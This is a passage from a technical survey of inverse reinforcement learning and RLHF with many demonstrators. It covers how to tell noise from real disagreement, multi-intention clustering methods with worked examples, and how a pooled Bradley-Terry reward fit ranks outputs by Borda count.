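That is impressive if the differences are noise, but troubling if they aren't. Suppose only features 1 and 2 exist and the −1s become −0.1. Under the true weights, A is now worth 2 and B and C are each worth 1.9, but only about one person in twenty chooses A, while the rest split evenly between B and C. The method would recommend A because it treats both camps as noisy versions of the same person. But they could be two groups with different tastes. Someone with weights of 1.5 and 0.5 values A at 2, B at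 2.95 and C at 0.85. A would be a compromise for that person, perhaps a reasonable one, but they would prefer B.

### One reward and different levels of skill

The second version of the assumption suits tasks that some people simply do better than others. Several methods use it, and they differ mainly in what information about the demonstrators an engineer must provide.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts*, Castro, Li and Zhang (2019) sort demonstrators into ranks and look for reward weights that separate the ranks by the widest margins. They point out that an expert's behaviour can hide important parts of the reward. If one road is good, another is slightly bad and a third is disastrous, an expert always takes the good road, and a learner that sees only the expert cannot tell the other two apart. Less skilled drivers who take the bad roads provide the missing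 information, as long as someone has ranked the drivers.

Castro and colleagues' method needs a ranking of the demonstrators. They applied it to GPS data from taxi drivers in Hangzhou, China, and ranked the drivers by how little of the day they spent without a passenger. This is a sensible measure of skill at finding passengers, but a driver who liked to take long breaks would count as a bad one.

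*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) uses comparisons instead of demonstrations. Each teacher says which of two items is better, and the algorithm takes every teacher's β as given. If all the teachers share one reward and each β is positive and finite, the learner's beliefs converge on that reward as the number of random questions grows.

They also found that a less rational teacher can be more informative. A perfectly rational teacher always chooses the better of two items, which reveals which is better but not by how much. A teacher with β = 1 who chooses the better item 60% of the time reveals that the difference in reward is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. As in the puddle example, this estimate depends on the assumed β. If the answers came from ten people, six of whom firmly preferred one item and four the other, the learner would mistake a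 strong disagreement for a small difference in quality.

Barnett and colleagues tested their algorithm on simulated restaurant recommendations, with weights on cleanliness, vegan options and spiciness. People probably don't all share one true weight on spiciness. Barnett and colleagues acknowledged that tastes in restaurants vary, and they left the case of teachers with different rewards to future work.

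An algorithm can also estimate skill from the demonstrations. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024) gives each person both a β and a lasting deviation from the true reward, so person i acts on the weights θ + εᵢ. Each demonstration must be labeled with who gave it, but nobody has to rank or grade the demonstrators. The algorithm fits θ, the deviations and the βs together, and people with a higher β have more influence on θ.

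This model can represent people with lasting differences in what they want, but it treats those differences as errors, which the data do not require. If two drivers have weights of −1 and +1 on position, the true weight could be 0, with deviations of −1 and +1, or it could be −1, with deviations of 0 and +2. Both versions predict exactly the same behaviour. Beliaev and Pedarsani note that the true weights are not the only ones that maximise the likelihood. Choosing among them requires a further rule, such as a preference for small deviations, and that rule would select a "true" weight even if both drivers were happy with their own side of the road. Giving more influence to people with a high β does not solve this, since someone with an unusual but firm preference also behaves consistently.

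A more recent method drops the model of how people make mistakes. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, start with a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best policy under the true reward. They keep only the reward functions under which every demonstrator's shortfall is within the limit. Adding a demonstrator can shrink this "feasible set" but never enlarge it.

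Kim and colleagues proved that the set can come close to the rewards that make the true best policy optimal, even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, as long as the demonstrators' strengths cover enough of the task. They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one. They measured how far the true best policy fell short of the optimum under the learned reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from one to 20, this gap dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. With a version of maximum-entropy IRL, it barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method infers the reward from the demonstrators' most common behaviour, which was usually to ignore a portal.

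They found a similar contrast when they trained a small language model on arithmetic problems with five demonstrators who could each use only one of five tools. The learned model preferred the correct answer to a nearly correct one 70% of the time, compared with 32% for maximum entropy. In tasks like these, demonstrators share a goal but have different skills, and pooling their behaviour loses what each of them knows.

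Applied to people with different goals, the method fails quietly. Suppose an engineer declares that none of the 100 drivers falls short by more than 0.1. The drivers who pass on the left rule out any reward that makes the right better by more than 0.1, and the drivers who pass on the right rule out the reverse. The remaining rewards all imply that the side hardly matters, though each group may care about it a great deal. The conflict never produces an error message, because a constant reward always fits. (Kim and colleagues avoid choosing such a reward by looking for one that separates the demonstrators from a policy known to be worse.)

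| Method | What it must know in advance | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Castro and colleagues | Each demonstrator's rank | One set of weights |
| Barnett and colleagues | Each teacher's β | Probabilities over one shared set of weights |
| Beliaev and Pedarsani | Who gave each demonstration | Shared weights, with a deviation and a β for each person |
| Kim and colleagues | A limit on each demonstrator's shortfall | A set of possible shared rewards |

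All four also assume that a single true reward exists.

### A shared moral grammar

In driving or arithmetic, an engineer can often check whether that assumption is reasonable. Noothigattu and colleagues also proposed it for moral values, suggesting that IRL from many people could align an AI system with society's values and that w* could represent a common set of moral propositions.

They justify this with an analogy from the philosopher John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). The linguist Noam Chomsky had argued that competent speakers know the grammar of their language but make mistakes because of factors such as distraction and limited memory. Rawls compared moral judgement to this. On the reading that Noothigattu and colleagues adopt, people share a "moral grammar" that their behaviour only approximates.

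This view has some support. People often act badly by their own standards when they are tired, frightened or have something to gain, and they may admit it afterwards. Some disagreements that appear to be moral are also about facts. Two people who argue about a speed limit may agree on how to weigh lives against time, but disagree about how many lives the limit would save. Noothigattu and colleagues add that research in moral psychology has validated Rawls's theory, citing a 2011 book by John Mikhail. Their theorem implies that averaging loses little if people's moral weights are nearly the same.

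But evidence that people share some moral rules does not show that they give those rules the same weight. Rawls later argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that reasonable people can agree on which considerations are relevant and still disagree about how much each one counts. In IRL terms, two people's rewards can have the same features but different weights without either person having made a mistake.

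A speaker who garbles a sentence will usually correct it when someone points it out, but many moral disagreements are not resolved this way. A vegetarian and a meat-eater may both know the facts about farming, have thought about the question for years and be able to explain the other's position, and still disagree. Treating the choices of one or both as noisy evidence of a shared truth requires an argument that at least one of them is wrong, and their behaviour does not provide that argument.

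Another problem with the analogy with language is that languages have different grammars. An English speaker puts the verb before the object and a Japanese speaker puts it after. Neither is making a mistake, and averaging their sentences would produce something nobody speaks. Even if all languages share some deeper structure, that structure alone doesn't determine where the verb goes in a particular sentence. Similarly, people could share a general capacity for moral judgement while their communities settle particular questions differently.

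Even a shared moral view may be a bad one. Noothigattu and colleagues warn in their ethics statement that learning from a group whose values are not centred on a reasonable moral system could lead to undesirable behaviour. If everyone in a society undervalues the interests of some outsiders, more data from that society would only make the learner more confident in the same mistake.

### Telling noise from disagreement

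One trajectory from each person cannot show whether their differences are noise, but repeated observations can help. Suppose each of 100 drivers passes 20 obstacles. If every driver has the same mild preference for the left and goes left 60% of the time, about 96 drivers will go left between 8 and 16 times. If instead 60 drivers always go left and 40 always go right, every driver's count will be either 20 or 0. Researchers can run this test only if the data show which trips belong to the same driver.

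The demonstrations should also come from varied situations. In the study of drivers on US Highway 101, individual rewards predicted new clips of the same driver better than a shared reward did, which suggests that the differences between drivers persisted across clips. But all of a driver's clips came from one pass along the road, so the differences might reflect a hurry that day. The evidence for lasting differences would be stronger if the same driver kept the same distance from other cars across different traffic, weeks and roads.

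Persistent deviations alone do not refute the like-minded model, because a person's noisy weights could stay the same for life. But the model also assumes that people deviate independently of one another, which a researcher can test by checking whether similar people deviate in similar ways. Suppose 30 of the 100 drivers have vans. If driving a van were unrelated to passing on the right, about 12 of the 40 drivers who pass on the right would have one. If all 30 van drivers are among those 40, independent noise is a very poor explanation. The researcher could also check whether a reward fitted to some of the van drivers predicts the other van drivers' behavior better than the pooled reward does.

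If a deviation doesn't recur in the same person or in similar people, it is probably noise, and pooling demonstrations is a reasonable way to reduce it. A recurring deviation has a cause, but that cause could still be a mistake. For example, the van drivers might all avoid the left because of a low branch, not knowing that the council cut it down last year. Telling them the branch is gone and watching whether they change sides would help show whether this is the reason. If they already know and still go right, they probably just prefer that side, and a single reward with noise is the wrong model for the group.

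## Fitting several reward functions to unlabelled demonstrations

If an engineer knows that the van drivers share one reward and the other drivers share another, she can run ordinary IRL on each group separately. But usually nobody has recorded which demonstrations belong together. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues give the example of a train station, where some people buy tickets and go to their trains while others wait in a visible place to meet a passenger. A camera records their movements but not their purposes. The intended use was surveillance, which sorts people into "normal" and "threatening". Multiple-intention IRL estimates the groups and their rewards at the same time. An intention is one of several reward functions that may have generated a demonstration.

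### Sorting and fitting by turns

Much later work builds on the method that Babeş-Vroman and colleagues published in 2011. It assumes K reward vectors, w₁ to w_K, and gives each one a share ρₖ, with the shares adding up to 1. Each demonstration comes about in two stages: chance picks intention k with probability ρₖ, and the demonstrator then acts on the reward wₖ. The log-likelihood of all the trajectories is

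L = Σᵢ log Σₖ ρₖ P(ζᵢ | wₖ)

A trajectory now needs only one of the K vectors to make it likely.

Given the intention behind each trajectory, finding the rewards would be easy, and given the rewards, so would finding the intentions. The algorithm has neither, so it starts from random rewards and shares and alternates between the two problems. Statisticians call this technique expectation-maximisation, or EM, and use it for many kinds of data with missing labels. The E step computes the probability that trajectory i came from intention k:

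zᵢₖ = ρₖ P(ζᵢ | wₖ) / Σⱼ ρⱼ P(ζᵢ | wⱼ)

The M step then updates the shares and the rewards:

ρₖ = (1/N) Σᵢ zᵢₖ and wₖ = the w that maximises Σᵢ zᵢₖ log P(ζᵢ | w)

The second formula is maximum-likelihood IRL with a weight on each trajectory. If zᵢₖ is 0.8, the trajectory counts as 0.8 of a demonstration for intention k, and the other intentions share the remaining 0.2. Any IRL algorithm can perform this step, and Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tried seven. As long as the M step improves the fit, a round of EM never lowers the likelihood.

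With the maximum-entropy model, setting the slope to zero gives a matching condition for each cluster:

E_wₖ[f] = Σᵢ zᵢₖ f(ζᵢ) / Σᵢ zᵢₖ

The policy for intention k matches the average features of the trajectories in its cluster, with each trajectory weighted by its probability of belonging to that cluster. Averaging within a cluster therefore discards the same kinds of information about its members that pooling discards about a whole group.

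### Ten recordings sorted by hand

Suppose an engineer has ten recordings, each showing one driver passing three obstacles. Four drivers pass on the left every time, two pass on the left twice, one passes on the left once, and three always pass on the right. The engineer sets K to 2 and starts with equal shares and position weights of about −0.69 for reward A and +0.69 for reward B. Since the ratio of left to right is e^(−2w), a driver goes left 80% of the time under reward A and 20% under reward B.

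If a driver goes left, left and right, reward A gives the recording a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128, and reward B gives it 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. The two rewards have equal shares, which cancel out, so the probability that A generated the recording is 0.128 / (0.128 + 0.032) = 0.8. Repeating this calculation for the other recordings completes the E step.

| Passes on the left | Recordings | Probability under A | Probability under B | Probability that A generated it |
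|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 4 | 0.512 | 0.008 | 0.985 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 0.128 | 0.032 | 0.800 |
| 1 of 3 | 1 | 0.032 | 0.128 | 0.200 |
| 0 of 3 | 3 | 0.008 | 0.512 | 0.015 |

In the M step, the last column sums to 5.78 over the ten recordings, so A's new share is 0.58. Weighting the recordings by that column gives A 15.2 passes on the left out of 17.4, or 88%, and leaves B with 1.8 out of 12.6, or 14%. The new position weights are −0.98 for A and +0.90 for B. These are further apart than before, so the next E step will assign the recordings to A or B with more certainty. A single reward fitted to all the recordings would have a weight of −0.13 and predict that everyone goes left 57% of the time, which is far from the rate of any driver in the first or last row.

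The shares affect the sorting too. If A had started with a share of 0.8, the driver who went left only once would have been equally likely to belong to either cluster, because 0.8 × 0.032 equals 0.2 × 0.128. This is correct probabilistic reasoning, but members of a small group therefore have to behave more distinctively before the algorithm places them in it.

The method also needs recordings with more than one choice, because the evidence for separate intentions comes from which choices occur together in the same recording.

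### Puddles and four styles of driving

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues first tried the clustering on a five-by-five grid with puddles. They used twelve trajectories, five from a simulated expert who always avoided the puddles and seven from one who ignored them. They set the number of clusters, K, to 5 to leave some flexibility, but the algorithm found only two distinct policies. It sorted the clear cases correctly and divided the probability between the two experts in ambiguous ones. For example, it gave one path from the expert who ignored puddles a 0.3 probability of having come from the other.

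The extra clusters did no harm because the researchers knew there were two experts and identified them by hand. Someone who counted clusters without knowing this would have reported five intentions.

Their other test used a highway simulator and four styles of driving. The "safe" driver avoided collisions and stayed on the road. The "student" avoided collisions but didn't mind going off-road. The "demolition" driver hit every car and stayed on the road, while the "nasty" driver hit every car and didn't mind going off-road. The algorithm clustered the recordings with K set to 6. The researchers then gave it a new recording in the student style and used the student's reward to score the algorithm's own driving.

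They compared it with a learner that used only the new recording and with another that mixed all the recordings as if one person had made them. The clustering learner made much better use of the data than either. Mixing the styles did worse, as one would expect when half the recordings show someone aiming at other cars and half show someone avoiding them.

One human subject acted out all four styles in turn, so "intention" in this experiment did not mean "person". The algorithm sorts trajectories without information about who produced them, unless an engineer adds it. It can therefore split one person's trajectories across several clusters or group trajectories from thousands of people into one.

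### Choosing the number of intentions

An engineer studying real people rarely knows K. Choi and Kim proposed a solution in 2012 that treats the number of intentions as one more unknown. They used a Dirichlet process, a probability model that allows any number of clusters. Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the same idea and set out its formulas. Suppose that there are M demonstrations and the algorithm has already assigned all but one of them. Before it looks at the last one, the probabilities are

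P(existing intention k) = Mₖ / (M − 1 + α)

P(a new intention) = α / (M − 1 + α)

where Mₖ is the number of other demonstrations already in cluster k, and α is a number that the researcher picks. If six of the first nine demonstrations belong to one intention and three to another, and α is 1, the tenth has a probability of 0.6 of joining the first, 0.3 of joining the second and 0.1 of starting a third. The algorithm multiplies these figures by how likely each reward makes the demonstration, as in the ordinary E step. It goes through the demonstrations again and again, opening new clusters and deleting empty ones. Statisticians call this the Chinese restaurant process, after a story about customers who tend to join the fuller tables.

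Choi and Kim's rewards were weighted sums of given features. Bighashdel and colleagues replaced these with a neural network. A large part of it, shared by all intentions, turns the features of a state into more useful ones, and a small separate part for each intention turns those into a reward. One of their test worlds was a 32-by-32 grid with an object of one of two colours on every square. Under one intention, a square was worth 5 points if exactly four of its neighbours had the first colour and -10 if five did. Under another, it was worth -10 with four such neighbours and nothing with five. A weighted sum of the neighbours' colours can't express such a rule. The new method imitated the simulated experts better than Choi and Kim's method or the 2011 one, especially in worlds like this.

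They also measured what happens when K is wrong. With 16 demonstrations for each reward, they varied the true number of rewards from one to six and compared their adaptive method with versions fixed at two and five clusters. Imitation was worse with too few clusters, because demonstrations of different rewards were grouped together, and with too many, because each reward had fewer demonstrations to learn from.

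A Dirichlet process still leaves the researcher a choice, of α instead of K. With α at 1, the formula implies about five intentions among 100 demonstrations before anyone looks at the behaviour, and with α at 2 it implies about eight. Bighashdel and colleagues found that values between 0.5 and 1 worked best, and that larger ones produced more intentions and worse imitation. They could judge this because they had written the true rewards themselves. Nobody knows the true rewards of real drivers, so the best available check is whether the extra clusters help to predict new behaviour.

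### Good fits with the wrong rewards

EM can also settle on a poor answer even when K is right. In the driving example, suppose both rewards start with the same weight. Every recording is then equally likely to belong to A or B, so the M step gives both clusters the pooled weight of −0.13. The next E step again splits every recording evenly, and the weights never change. Random starting points avoid this problem, but EM still often stops at a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves even though a better one exists.

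In *LiMIIRL*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) used a standard algorithm to cluster the trajectories by their feature totals, then fitted a reward to each cluster. They started EM from these rewards, and proved that this starting point is close to a stable solution if the intentions' typical trajectories have clearly different features.

Their test world had three kinds of terrain, such as water and grass, and simulated travellers who each preferred one kind. In 100 repetitions, EM needed about 17 rounds from a random start and between three and four from the best of the prepared ones. The more important difference was in the answers:

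| Score (lower is better) | Random start | Prepared start | Given the true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misfit to new trajectories | 20.05 | 19.65 | 19.65 |
| Error in sorting trajectories | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Return lost by using the learned rewards | 6.75 | 3.70 | 3.65 |

With a random start, the first row hardly changes, while the loss in the last row almost doubles. Snoswell and colleagues concluded that many local optima fit the behaviour about equally well but differ greatly in the quality of their rewards. With human demonstrators, a researcher can compute only the first row, where the problem would hardly have shown.

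### Grouping the behaviour first

Another family of methods uses generative adversarial imitation, which trains a policy to produce trajectories that a second network can't distinguish from the demonstrations. To handle several intentions, these methods give the policy a code, such as a number from 1 to K, and train it so that a network can recover the code from the resulting trajectory. Each code then comes to represent one way of behaving. These methods work with continuous movements and need no hand-written features, but K is again fixed.

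Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that such methods sort the behaviour and learn the rewards in a single process, so a failure in one damages the other and is hard to diagnose. Their method, CoMI-IRL, sorts the behaviour first. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, turns each trajectory into a list of numbers. It is trained contrastively, so that two slightly altered encodings of the same trajectory lie close together, as do segments cut from it, while different trajectories lie apart. The method then links each trajectory to its nearest neighbours and finds tightly connected communities in the resulting graph, without fixing their number in advance. Finally, it runs ordinary single-reward IRL on each community.

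The researchers tested CoMI-IRL on five simulated robots. For each robot, they trained policies with different goals, such as running forwards, running backwards or balancing, and recorded 100 demonstrations of each. Their main baseline was Ess-InfoGAIL, a generative method from 2023 that must be given K and a few labelled examples. The scores below measure how well the clusters agreed with the true goals, where 1 is a perfect match.

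| Robot | True goals | Ess-InfoGAIL with the correct K | Ess-InfoGAIL with its worst K | CoMI-IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (two-joint arm) | 6 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Pusher (four-joint arm) | 6 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Walker (two legs) | 3 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 3 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| HalfCheetah (flat runner) | 3 | 0.76 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

CoMI-IRL's policies also earned significantly more of the true reward on all five robots. Some of these tasks were easy. On Pusher and Hopper, a basic clustering algorithm given the right K and the raw trajectories also scored 1.00. The gain from the new encoding is clearer on Reacher and Walker, where different goals produce overlapping movements.

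On Reacher, CoMI-IRL found twelve clusters instead of six because it separated demonstrations that reached the same target with the elbow bent up from those with it bent down. Mone and colleagues count this as a strength, since an operator can then choose the elbow position as well as the target. It is less helpful for learning what the demonstrators wanted. The true reward depended only on the distance between the fingertip and the target, but a reward learned from elbow-up demonstrations also penalises bending the elbow down. CoMI-IRL's individual rewards were therefore further from the true reward (0.71, where 0 is a perfect match) than those of Ess-InfoGAIL with K set to 6 (0.62). Using the higher of the two rewards for each target reduced CoMI-IRL's score to 0.54, but that requires knowing which clusters share a target.

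A behaviour-first method, which groups trajectories by how they move, would put a person who cycles to work and a person who drives there in different clusters, even though they may want the same thing. It would also fail to distinguish two people who take the same road, one for the view and the other because it is quick.

Each goal in this experiment had the same number of demonstrations. Mone and colleagues warn that communities become harder to detect in larger data sets with groups of unequal size, and most human populations are large and have such groups.

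### Clustering a society by its values

Up to this point, the clusters have had no names, and a researcher has to look at each reward and guess what it means. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, start from a list of named values instead. Their method learns one reward for each value, and everybody shares these. People differ only in how much weight they put on each value. If R(s, a) is the list of value rewards for an action a in state s, the reward of person j is

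Rⱼ(s, a) = Wⱼ · R(s, a)

with weights that are positive and add up to 1. In their firefighting simulation the values were professionalism, which means following best practice, and proximity, which means saving lives at all costs. Suppose that a risky rescue scores −1 on professionalism and +1 on proximity. A firefighter with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 gives it a reward of 0.4, and one with the opposite weights gives it −0.4.

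The method learns from comparisons between pairs of trajectories instead of demonstrations, because the researchers worried that a reward inferred from behaviour might identify the best action but rank the others badly. Each simulated agent reports which trajectory better serves each value and which it prefers overall. An EM procedure then assigns each agent to the cluster whose weights best predict its answers. The data record which agent gave each answer, so this method clusters agents, whereas the 2011 method clusters trajectories.

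The firefighting society had 15 agents, three for each of five sets of weights. In ten runs, the method found four clusters eight times and five clusters twice, and its clusters matched the agents' preferences in 96.8% of the comparisons it had not trained on. An earlier method that learns the value rewards without looking for groups reached 92.2% when the researchers grouped the agents afterwards. A driving simulation with the values of achievement, safety and comfort had 28 agents with 14 sets of weights. The method grouped them into four to six clusters and matched their preferences in 90.8% of comparisons, against 89.0% for the earlier method. It is designed to favour a few clearly different clusters, so it merges agents with similar weights.

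Each cluster gets its own policy, which maximises the reward defined by that cluster's weights. Separate policies suit a service that can treat its users differently. But a fire brigade with one burning building needs a single plan, and the method does not specify how to choose one policy for all the clusters.

The method also assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest medicine as a field where this holds. Every simulated agent in their experiments used the same value rewards, so the results can't show how the method would cope with people who all care about safety but disagree about what is safe. Each agent also provided 200 comparisons on every value and another 200 on its overall preferences, many more than most survey respondents would give.

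### What a cluster can stand for

Clusters are harder to interpret in real data. Snoswell and colleagues applied their method to GPS records of taxis in Porto, Portugal, on a network of almost 300,000 road segments. The features were the type of road, the number of lanes and the part of the city. A preliminary analysis suggested about three clusters. One reward, with a share of 85–90%, favoured roads with higher speed limits. Most drivers also seemed to prefer the northern and western suburbs, perhaps because a large ring road runs through them. The remaining rewards favoured other areas, such as the eastern suburbs, or roads other than highways.

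The apparent taste for the eastern suburbs probably arose because some trips went there, not because drivers like the area. The model had a feature for the part of the city but none for the reason for the trip. Snoswell and colleagues also point out that a driver may take a different route because the passenger asks for the cheapest or the fastest one. The intention is then the passenger's, and one driver's trips in a single shift may fall into several clusters. The 85–90% is a share of trips, which would equal the share of drivers only if every driver kept to one intention and supplied the same number of trips.

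The reward within each cluster is also ambiguous. Many rewards can still explain the same behaviour after the data is split, and there is less data in each cluster to narrow them down. In some runs, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues found two clusters with different value weights but the same best policy. A companion study, *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026), used a route-choice problem based on Shanghai's roads, where correlations among the values made an agent's weights harder to learn. If the quickest roads are usually also the most comfortable, it is hard to tell from a driver's routes which of the two matters more to that driver, and so whether the driver would take a quick but bumpy road.

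People also change their aims partway through a task, but all of the methods above assign one reward to a whole trajectory. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) studied students using a tutoring program that let them decide how to work on each problem. Clustering the students' records by reward predicted their decisions better than assuming one reward for everybody. Another method, THEMES, cuts each record into stretches of similar behaviour and lets the reward change between them. It outperformed the methods with fixed rewards on one educational and three clinical data sets. A student who starts out trying to understand the material and later tries only to finish would fit this pattern, but better prediction alone can't distinguish a new aim from tiredness.

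An engineer who wants to cluster people rather than trips can link each person's records and require them to share a cluster. That would stop the Porto method from splitting one driver among several clusters, but it would also require the method to assign the student a single aim for the whole morning.

### A guess about one person

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues clustered old recordings in order to serve someone new. The learner sees a short trajectory ζ from this person and has to act on their behalf. It first uses the formula from the E step to find P(wₖ | ζ), the probability of each reward given that trajectory. It then chooses the policy with the highest expected return, given these probabilities. A policy π with feature expectations μ(π) is worth wₖ · μ(π) if the person's reward is wₖ, so its expected worth is

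Σₖ P(wₖ | ζ) (wₖ · μ(π)) = (Σₖ P(wₖ | ζ) wₖ) · μ(π)

The right-hand side is the return of π under the average of the cluster rewards, each weighted by its probability. The learner can therefore solve one ordinary planning problem using this averaged reward.

Now suppose that a machine has to serve many people at once. It knows each person's reward wᵢ and gives each person a weight aᵢ. If it maximises the weighted sum of their returns, it solves

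Σᵢ aᵢ (wᵢ · μ(π)) = (Σᵢ aᵢ wᵢ) · μ(π)

The two formulas have the same algebra, so with the same numbers the two machines choose the same policy. But the weights in the first formula are probabilities over one person's possible rewards, only one of which is real. In the second formula all the rewards are real, and the weights are how much each person counts.

In the driving example, the starting rewards have position weights of −0.69 for A and +0.69 for B. A self-driving car picks up a passenger whose one recording shows two passes on the left and one on the right, so the passenger is an A with probability 0.8. The average weight, using these probabilities, is about −0.42, and the car goes left. A minibus carries ten passengers, eight known to be As and two known to be Bs. If each passenger counts equally, the average weight is also about −0.42, and the minibus goes left too.

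More recordings then show that the car's passenger passed the next three obstacles on the right, which cuts the probability of A to about 6%. The averaged weight rises to +0.61, so the car switches to the right. For the minibus, more recordings only make it more certain that eight passengers want the left and two want the right. The weights stay at 0.8 and 0.2, so the bus keeps going left on every trip, against the two passengers' preference.

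A compromise policy has a different purpose in the two cases. Suppose both kinds of passenger rate a third route at 0.6, their preferred side at 1 and the other side at 0. If a car's passenger is equally likely to be an A or a B, the car should take the third route, because either side has an expected value of only 0.5. This protects against a wrong guess, and the car can drop the compromise as soon as it learns which kind of passenger it has. For a bus with one A and one B, the third route has the highest average rating for as long as they share the bus.

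The two readings are easiest to confuse when the learner has seen nothing of the new person. The probabilities then equal ρₖ, the share of demonstrations each cluster explains, and the averaged reward is Σₖ ρₖ wₖ. This is a reasonable first guess about a stranger from the same population, but using it to decide for the whole population would give people influence in proportion to the number of demonstrations they supplied, and nothing in the likelihood supports that rule over another. The car could ask a single passenger which side they prefer and follow the answer, but asking all ten people on the minibus would produce eight answers for the left and two for the right.

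## Pooled comparison labels as a voting rule

Asking people which of two options they prefer is the basis of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots. Few people could demonstrate a good answer to every question a chatbot receives, but most can say which of two answers is better. Annotators therefore compare pairs of outputs, and the developer fits one reward r to everyone's labels with the Bradley-Terry model:

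P(y over z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

P(y over z) is the probability that an annotator prefers output y to output z. This is the Boltzmann-rational model with two options and β set to 1. The developer then trains the language model to produce outputs with a high reward, usually with a penalty for moving far from its earlier behaviour. As with pooled demonstrations, the formula has no variable for who gave each label. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) argues that when annotators really disagree, fitting the reward is no longer pure estimation, because it also combines their conflicting preferences. The rule used to combine them is close to an eighteenth-century voting method.

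### The fit ranks outputs by Borda count

Under the Borda count, each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. With unlimited data and an unrestricted reward, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks outputs in the same order as the Borda count. The proof below follows the survey by Halpern and colleagues.

Take a single prompt (a user's request) and a finite set of possible outputs. The developer draws pairs of outputs at random, and each output y has probability D(y) of being drawn. With unlimited labels, P(y over z) is simply the share of people who prefer y to z. The Borda score of y is its average share of support against a randomly drawn opponent:

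B(y) = Σ_z D(z) P(y over z)

A comparison of y with itself counts as one half. If all outputs are equally likely, ranking by B gives the same order as adding up points.

The fit minimises the negative log-likelihood of the labels:

L(r) = − Σ_y Σ_z D(y) D(z) P(y over z) log σ(r(y) − r(z))

"Unrestricted" means that r can give each output any number, whatever it gives the others. The slope of L can therefore be taken for one output at a time. When y wins against z, raising r(y) lowers the loss in proportion to 1 − σ(r(y) − r(z)). When y loses, raising r(y) increases the loss in proportion to σ(r(y) − r(z)). Weighting the two cases by how often they happen gives

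∂L/∂r(y) = D(y) Σ_z D(z) [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y over z)]

At the best-fitting reward r*, this slope is zero for every output, so

B(y) = Σ_z D(z) σ(r*(y) − r*(z))

For each output, the average win rate that the model predicts equals the actual one, much as a maximum-entropy fit reproduces average features. The function g(t) = Σ_z D(z) σ(t − r*(z)) increases with t because each of its terms does. Every output's Borda score B(y) equals g(r*(y)), so one output has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

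The proof holds even if nobody follows the Bradley-Terry model and no two people agree. Ernst Zermelo published the win-rate identity in a 1929 paper on scoring tournaments. Bradley and Terry (1952) and Ford (1957) rediscovered it, and Daniels (1969) and Jech (1983) restated it, all assuming that the true preferences followed the model. Anderson and colleagues (2009) stated the theorem in nearly its present form. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) applied it to RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*.

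Real reward models only approximate these conditions. They are trained on a small sample of comparisons, and a single neural network scores the answers to every prompt. This can break even the weakest guarantee of the Borda count, which is that an output everyone prefers to another gets the higher score. Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that a reward built as a weighted sum of fixed features can rank such a pair in the wrong order. The same weights must fit all the comparisons, and the best overall fit may get a unanimous one wrong. Hollender and Kraiczy extended the result to richer kinds of reward.

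### A hundred voters and three answers

Suppose that 60 people rank answer A over B over C, and 40 rank B over C over A. B gets one point from each of the 60 and two from each of the 40, for a total of 140. A gets two points from each of the 60, for a total of 120, and C gets 40. B therefore has the highest reward, although 60 of the 100 people prefer A to B.

If the developer compares all the pairs equally often, the fitted reward of B is about 0.31 higher than that of A, which is about 1.24 higher than that of C. These rewards predict the wrong majority for the first pair:

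| Comparison | Share of people | Share the fitted reward predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The errors cancel in the averages, so B still wins 70% of its comparisons in both columns. But further training can turn a small lead into a large one. In the idealised version of RLHF, the probability of each answer is proportional to its original probability multiplied by exp(k × reward), where k is larger when the penalty for change is weaker. If the three answers start out equally likely and k is 10, the chatbot gives answer B about 95% of the time.

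Whether B is a fair compromise depends on how strongly people feel about each answer, which the rankings do not record. Nobody ranks B last, while 40 people rank A last. If the 60 find A only slightly better than B, and the 40 find A offensive, most people would probably accept B as the answer to give everyone. If the 60 find B useless and the 40 think all three answers are fine, choosing B overrides a majority for very little gain. Halpern and colleagues note in the survey that Borda favours broadly acceptable outputs, and that its critics complain it rewards bland ones for the same reason.

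C also affects the result, though it is nobody's first choice. With only A and B, A would win. With all three, B wins only if C makes up more than a fifth of the outputs the developer samples, because B beats C by a wider margin than A does. So the developer's choice of which outputs to show people can determine whether A or B wins.

The result would also reverse if developers collected several labels for each pair and kept only the majority's choice, as many do. A then wins both of its contests and B wins one, so the fit puts A first. Ranking options by the number of majority contests they win is called the Copeland rule. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), developers differ strikingly in how they handle such choices, and their technical reports often give only partial reasons or none.

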